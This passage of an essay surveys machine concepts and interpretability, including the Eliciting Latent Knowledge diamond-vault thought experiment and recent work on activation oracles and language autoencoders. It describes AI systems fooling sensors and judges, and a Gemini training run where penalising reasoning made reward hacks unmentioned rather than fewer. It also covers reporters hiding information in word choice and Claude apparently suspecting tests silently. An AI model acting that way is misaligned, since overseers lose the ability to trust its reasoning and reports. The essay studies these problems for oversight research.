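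Descriptions can still help people begin to learn a concept. Schut and colleagues drew a graph that links AlphaZero's concepts to human ones that tend to occur in the same positions. It links the bishop concept to "space" and "recapture". Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig* to an English speaker through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The listener gets the general idea and learns the rest from examples.

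### Will human and machine concepts converge?

New words would also be unnecessary if machines ended up with human concepts anyway. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect this. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most details of a system don't affect anything far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its wider effects. A gas contains trillions of moving molecules, but someone across the room needs to know only its temperature and pressure. Many kinds of mind should therefore learn the same summaries, and these should largely be the concepts people already use. The program that rediscovered El Niño fits this idea well.

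Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different tasks and kinds of data.

AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that AI systems can develop the same concepts as people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) accurately read many human chess concepts off its network, although it was trained without human games. Language models are weaker evidence because they learn from human-written text and could have copied our concepts from it. Even in AlphaZero, a concept that researchers can read off the network may not affect which moves it plays.

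Other findings count against full convergence. When Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected the usual similarity measures for model size, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, according to Pierucci and colleagues. The models still matched in which things they placed close together. Two models might both place robins next to sparrows, for example, but one might place birds closer to fish and the other closer to aircraft. According to Schut's thesis, a model's representations also depend on its training data. When Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, continued a French sentence about a boat, its internal activity pointed to English words for the nouns. Models with less varied training data relied on English more. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law is another counterexample, since gravity is about as natural an abstraction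 as any in physics.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines overtake people, because we cannot yet have the concepts behind skills we don't possess. But a machine can also win by applying familiar concepts more accurately or by calculating further ahead, and AlphaZero's search does calculate far more than any human can. Their argument from adversarial examples is stronger. These are inputs in which a change that means nothing to a person completely alters a model's answer. They show that a model can give the same answers as people on ordinary inputs and still divide categories differently.

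On this evidence, people and machines are likely to share many concepts but not all. Pierucci and colleagues point out that even if two models arrive at the same distinction, people might still have no concept for it.

### Distinctions with no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues go further than Hewitt and colleagues. They suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and call these "xeno-representations". A distinction does not qualify just because a language lacks a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue and English does not, but English speakers can still see the difference and describe it.

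Their formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. A distinction sorts a network's internal states into those that have some property and those that don't. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that the distinctions can't all be put into a numbered list, even an endless one. All finite descriptions can be listed this way, so some distinctions have no finite description. Real networks have finitely many states, so a description always exists in principle, but it may be impossibly long. For example, ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states, and the number of ways to sort those states into two groups has 309 digits.

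This argument is theoretical, and it proves less than it may seem to. It applies equally to the water in a bathtub, which also has more possible distinctions than anyone could describe, but nearly all of them are arbitrary and nothing in the water depends on them. The important question is whether a trained model uses any distinction that people cannot grasp, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can answer it.

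They propose looking for structures that researchers can find reliably, that alter the model's behaviour when changed, and that give weak or inconsistent results when researchers try to say what they mean. The third property is hard to interpret, because a failure to find a meaning may be the researchers' fault, as it may have been with the neuron for cats and cars.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that researchers would keep finding familiar concepts even if strange ones were common, because most methods start from a human label and search for a match. This is a fair criticism and explains how strange concepts could have gone unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that they exist. The chess study did search without labels, but it kept only concepts that a student network could learn, and people then seem to have learned some of them. It therefore can't show whether there are others that nobody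 could learn.

### Puzzles without an answer key

In chess, AlphaZero's move is a good standard for judging a student's answer because the program is stronger than any human, and anyone who doubts the move can play on from the position to see who wins. In medicine or politics, such a check may take years or never happen.

Suppose a hospital used the same method with the network that predicts knee pain. Radiologists would study X-rays alongside the network's scores until they could predict the score for a new knee. Their predictions would improve just as much if the network responded to the make of the X-ray machine instead of real damage. They could tell the difference only with evidence from outside the network, such as patients' reports of pain at a clinic with other machines.

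Puzzles can work without an outside check if the overseer wants to predict what a system will do, because the system's output is then the right answer by definition, and she can get it by running the system. The puzzles can teach her the system's mistakes as well as its insights. But if she wants to know whether the output is good, she can't use that output as the answer key. The puzzles would train her to agree with the system, and she could easily mistake agreement for understanding.

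This is less of a problem when people can follow the machine's reasons. The grandmaster who had moved the bishop straight to e3 read AlphaZero's calculations and could see why the detour was clever. Schut also suggests letting experts play against the program, so that they find out why their own ideas fail. Such reasons help wherever people can check the steps of an answer they could not have found themselves.

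Teachers could also include puzzles that they know the machine gets wrong. A learner who has understood a useful concept should reject at least some of the machine's wrong answers. One who accepts them all has probably learned only to imitate the machine.

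## The diamond in the vault: translating a machine's knowledge into human terms

A machine trained to answer people's questions can learn to repeat what they believe, even when its own calculations support a different answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this worry precise with a thought experiment about a diamond. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to keep advanced AI safe.

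### The vault and its camera

An AI runs a vault whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes recent camera footage and a possible plan, then predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many plans, estimates how people would rate the predicted footage for each, and carries out the plan with the best estimated rating.

People can't follow most of these plans. One plan might lock a door just before a thief reaches it, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a perfect fake. Both end with footage of a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate them equally. The AI can choose the second plan without intending to deceive anyone, because its search finds whatever produces good footage.

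More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A capable enough system guarding the diamond might find plans that fool every sensor, and people would have to keep adding new ones.

The predictor's calculations contain information that the footage doesn't show. Suppose a thief hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the picture will tear an hour later. To forecast the tear, the predictor must take the picture into account, so in this limited sense it "knows" about the picture. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and they call the problem of getting a model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

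### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases in which a weak AI operates the vault and they can easily spot any tampering, and hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

Christiano and colleagues imagine the predictor and the person each using a network of linked variables to model the world. They describe two reporters that this training could produce:

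- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond among the points and picks the matching value.
- **The human simulator** uses only the footage and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

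The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training score can't distinguish them. When the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator scores higher. If people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong, an accurate translator matches 990 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

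The simulator's answers use a familiar word, but they fail Marconato and colleagues' test for whether a variable's name is accurate. Hanging a picture in front of the lens can change the simulator's answer about the diamond even though nobody has touched the diamond.

### Favouring the simpler reporter

One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions from footage, while the translator needs only a dictionary that links the predictor's variables to human concepts. Training could therefore minimise

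error in the answers + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Neither reporter makes errors on the easy cases, so the simpler one wins.

The counterexample is a predictor whose variables are very different from ours. The human model stays the same size, but the dictionary gets longer the more the two vocabularies differ.

| What the predictor's model contains | Length of dictionary | Length of human model | Reporter that training favours |
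|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 pages | 1,000 pages | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 200 pages | 1,000 pages | Direct translator |
| Variables unlike any human concept | 5,000 pages | 1,000 pages | Human simulator |

Another proposal rewards reporters for relying on variables that the predictor computes early. A theft comes before the footage that hides it, so the translator should be able to answer sooner. But suppose a thief first makes the camera replay old footage and only then decides whether to take the diamond. The predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe. A reporter rewarded for speed may answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

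In early 2022 the group offered prizes for better ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen goes up in front of the lens faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The thefts are nearly identical, so the translator keeps answering "no", while the simulator suddenly switches to "yes". However, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that greatly alters the meaning. The translator's answers would then jump too.

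These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail in the systems people build. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can describe a coherent failure, however unlikely. They chose this strict standard because a method that depends on people outsmarting the AI could stop working with little warning. For a given system, only experiments can show whether a complexity penalty is enough.

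### When no variable stands for the diamond

The dictionary grows long when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that two models of the world contain different things. A person's model contains diamonds and thieves, but a predictor's might contain only atoms. The translator would then have to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues find examples from physics useful for showing how a machine's variables could differ from ours, but they don't think a mismatch of that kind is likely. They also imagine an AI that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the machine's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and may have no short explanation.

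The double pendulum is a mild, real example, because no single learned variable represented a velocity. Researchers could recover the velocities only by using measured values. In the vault, people have no correct measurements for the cases that matter most.

A mismatch can also show that a human question is unclear. Suppose the thief leaves another real diamond of the same size and cut. A jeweller might think the replacement makes up for the loss, but an owner who inherited the original would not. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and ask only that the reporter answer correctly when the answer is clear, for example when the pedestal holds a piece of glass.

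### Does translation need a shared concept?

One objection is that the thought experiment makes two conflicting assumptions, that the predictor's model of the world may be arbitrarily strange and that it keeps track of whether the diamond is there. If nothing in the model keeps track of the diamond, there is no correct translation, only mappings that happen to fit people's answers. A flexible enough mapping can fit those answers even when applied to an untrained network. If something in the model does keep track of the diamond, people and the machine already share the concept to some extent.

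Christiano and colleagues give three conditions for saying that a model knew better than the answer it gave. The model must understand the question, which it could show by predicting how people would answer many variations of it. The answer must be clearly wrong. The model must also know that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the effects of an event but denies that the event happened. For example, the predictor might forecast that the picture will tear and reveal an empty pedestal, while the reporter answers that the diamond never left. A model can meet these conditions without a single variable for the diamond, as long as some combination of its variables differs between a theft and an ordinary night.

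That answers much of the objection, but only where the theft affects something the predictor has to forecast. The networks trained on Othello often kept track of which moves were legal but lost track of the colours of the discs. Similarly, if the camera will replay old footage for ever, training on footage alone does not push a predictor to work out where the diamond is, and even a perfect translator could not report a location that the predictor had never worked out.

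It could still report that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues point out that people could then reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. So translation can be useful even if the machine shares only some of our concepts, which the chess research suggests is likely.

### Why causes do not tell us what is good

The best argument for translating a machine's knowledge into human concepts, instead of learning the machine's variables, is that an overseer needs those concepts to say what she wants. Suppose the predictor listed the position of every atom in the vault under every possible plan. Under two of the plans, a man leaves with the diamond in his briefcase, but in one he has bought it and in the other he has stolen it. The list might contain enough information to tell the plans apart, including the ink on a contract, but nothing in it marks one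 as good and the other as bad. The overseer needs concepts such as "consent" and "property" to make that judgment.

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* develops this argument with a simplified model of a person, who chooses the action with the highest expected value of

u(X)

Here X stands for the variables in her own model of the world, and u measures how much she values each possible state of them. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that she infers them from what she sees and hears. They include trees, cars and other people's happiness.

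A person cares about how things really are, not just how they look to her. She wants strangers to be happy, even those she will never meet. But she doesn't care about molecules for their own sake. An AI built to help her has to find out what in the world, if anything, the variables in her model of it, such as happiness, refer to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

A person's choices alone can't show what she wants, because they also depend on her beliefs. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but fails to notice killings that no picture shows. The AI concludes that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news. It makes the same mistake as the human simulator, treating what she would believe as what matters.

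The argument shows that a purely causal vocabulary is incomplete, but it doesn't require a machine to predict in human concepts. The machine could make predictions in terms of atoms, as long as someone can connect its forecasts to what people value.

### When a concept refers to nothing

Wentworth tests the idea with someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. An AI that adopts her model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so her wish has no definite meaning in it. Wentworth leaves the dilemma unsolved.

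Suppose a widow sets a place at dinner for her husband's ghost and asks a household robot to keep him content. The robot could secretly move the cutlery to make her believe he is there, but this would deceive her without giving her what she asked for. It could ignore the request because ghosts don't exist, but the ritual may also be her way of remembering him. A better robot would set the table, refuse to fake any signs, and ask her what the meal means to her. Her answer might change if she stopped believing in ghosts.

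We can thus start from the concept "ghost" when asking what she wants, but it can't settle the question. The same is true of more ordinary concepts, such as "good cholesterol", the common name for HDL. A patient may ask his doctor to raise his HDL, which exists, but raising it probably does little for the heart. He presumably wants a healthy heart, so a doctor who knows the causes of heart disease can serve him better by questioning his request than by granting it.

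### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

The thought experiment predicts trouble when people train a machine on how its answers look to them, and an accident at Google offers some evidence for this. Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Overseers can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

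Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run did not produce a released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

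To see how these figures fit together, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the number then rose by 26%.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An overseer counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, while the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions of hacking, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

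This supports one part of the thought experiment, which is that rewarding words that look good to a judge can improve the words without improving the behaviour. But the model left things out of its reasoning, whereas the human simulator gives false answers to direct questions. There was also no sign of an ontology mismatch, since both the researchers and the model could describe a shortcut in ordinary words. The researchers could find unmentioned shortcuts by examining the solutions, a second source of evidence that people don't have in the vault.

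### Progress on translation since 2025

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of judges who can be fooled. They tell the model during training how easily its judge is misled, then ask it to answer for a judge who can't be misled. They tested this on a small language model that had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. During training, the model also earned rewards for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label stated how much it would be rewarded for doing so. At test time, the label described a judge who gave no reward for agreeing with wrong answers, a setting the model had never encountered.

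The model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. It is also unclear whether it would work in the vault, because a reporter asked to answer for a judge who can't be fooled might imitate a very careful person, who would still believe the perfect fake.

Other researchers read a model's internal activity directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activity, which makes them similar to the reporter. In one test, an oracle had to extract a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word but never state it. In another, it had to detect that further training had made a model misaligned. Anyone can question an oracle without the special preparation that earlier methods needed for each task.

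However, an oracle can answer well without reading any latent knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that. This resembles the human simulator, which answers from the footage. A question whose answer is in the text can't show which the oracle is doing. The secret word is a better test because it may appear nowhere in the text.

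Oracles have other faults that matter to an overseer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a warning that they often answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that an oracle trained further on models with a secret word can lose the ability to detect particular concepts instead of improving at it.

Training an oracle usually requires questions with known answers, much like the easy cases in the vault. A method from Anthropic avoids this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together. One describes a model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Their score is

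1 − (error of the rebuilt activity) / (error of always guessing the average activity)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the translators reached 0.6 to 0.8. No person has to judge whether a description is true, so there is no direct reward for telling people what they already believe.

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in 2022. Several entrants to its prize competition proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers helped another AI guess the predictor's internal activity. The centre's counterexample was a reporter that hides information in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions people can't check. The other AI could decode this information, while people would read the answers as ordinary statements.

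A later experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows that a good reconstruction score is little evidence that a description is true. Researchers first trained one translator on sensible descriptions of texts and another on deliberately false ones. Both then learned to rebuild the model's activity, with final scores of 0.70 and 0.68. Yet an AI judge rated only 7.6% of the first translator's claims as true, and 0.7% of the second's. Both may have scored well partly because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps a great deal with reconstruction. False claims may also follow a pattern that the rebuilding network can learn to decode.

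Anthropic's translator for Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, was more accurate but also made things up. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means.

Some of these checks are convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translator's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

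They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into internal activity, and added the difference to Claude's internal activity. The poem changed as they intended about half the time, most often ending in "mouse" or "house".

The researchers also found signs that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without mentioning it. Nobody can directly check what Claude believed, so the researchers looked at whether these signs varied as expected. The signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the translator detects something related to being tested, but weaker evidence that "Claude suspects a test" is the right translation, because the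 same pattern would appear if the translator were responding to artificial-sounding prompts.
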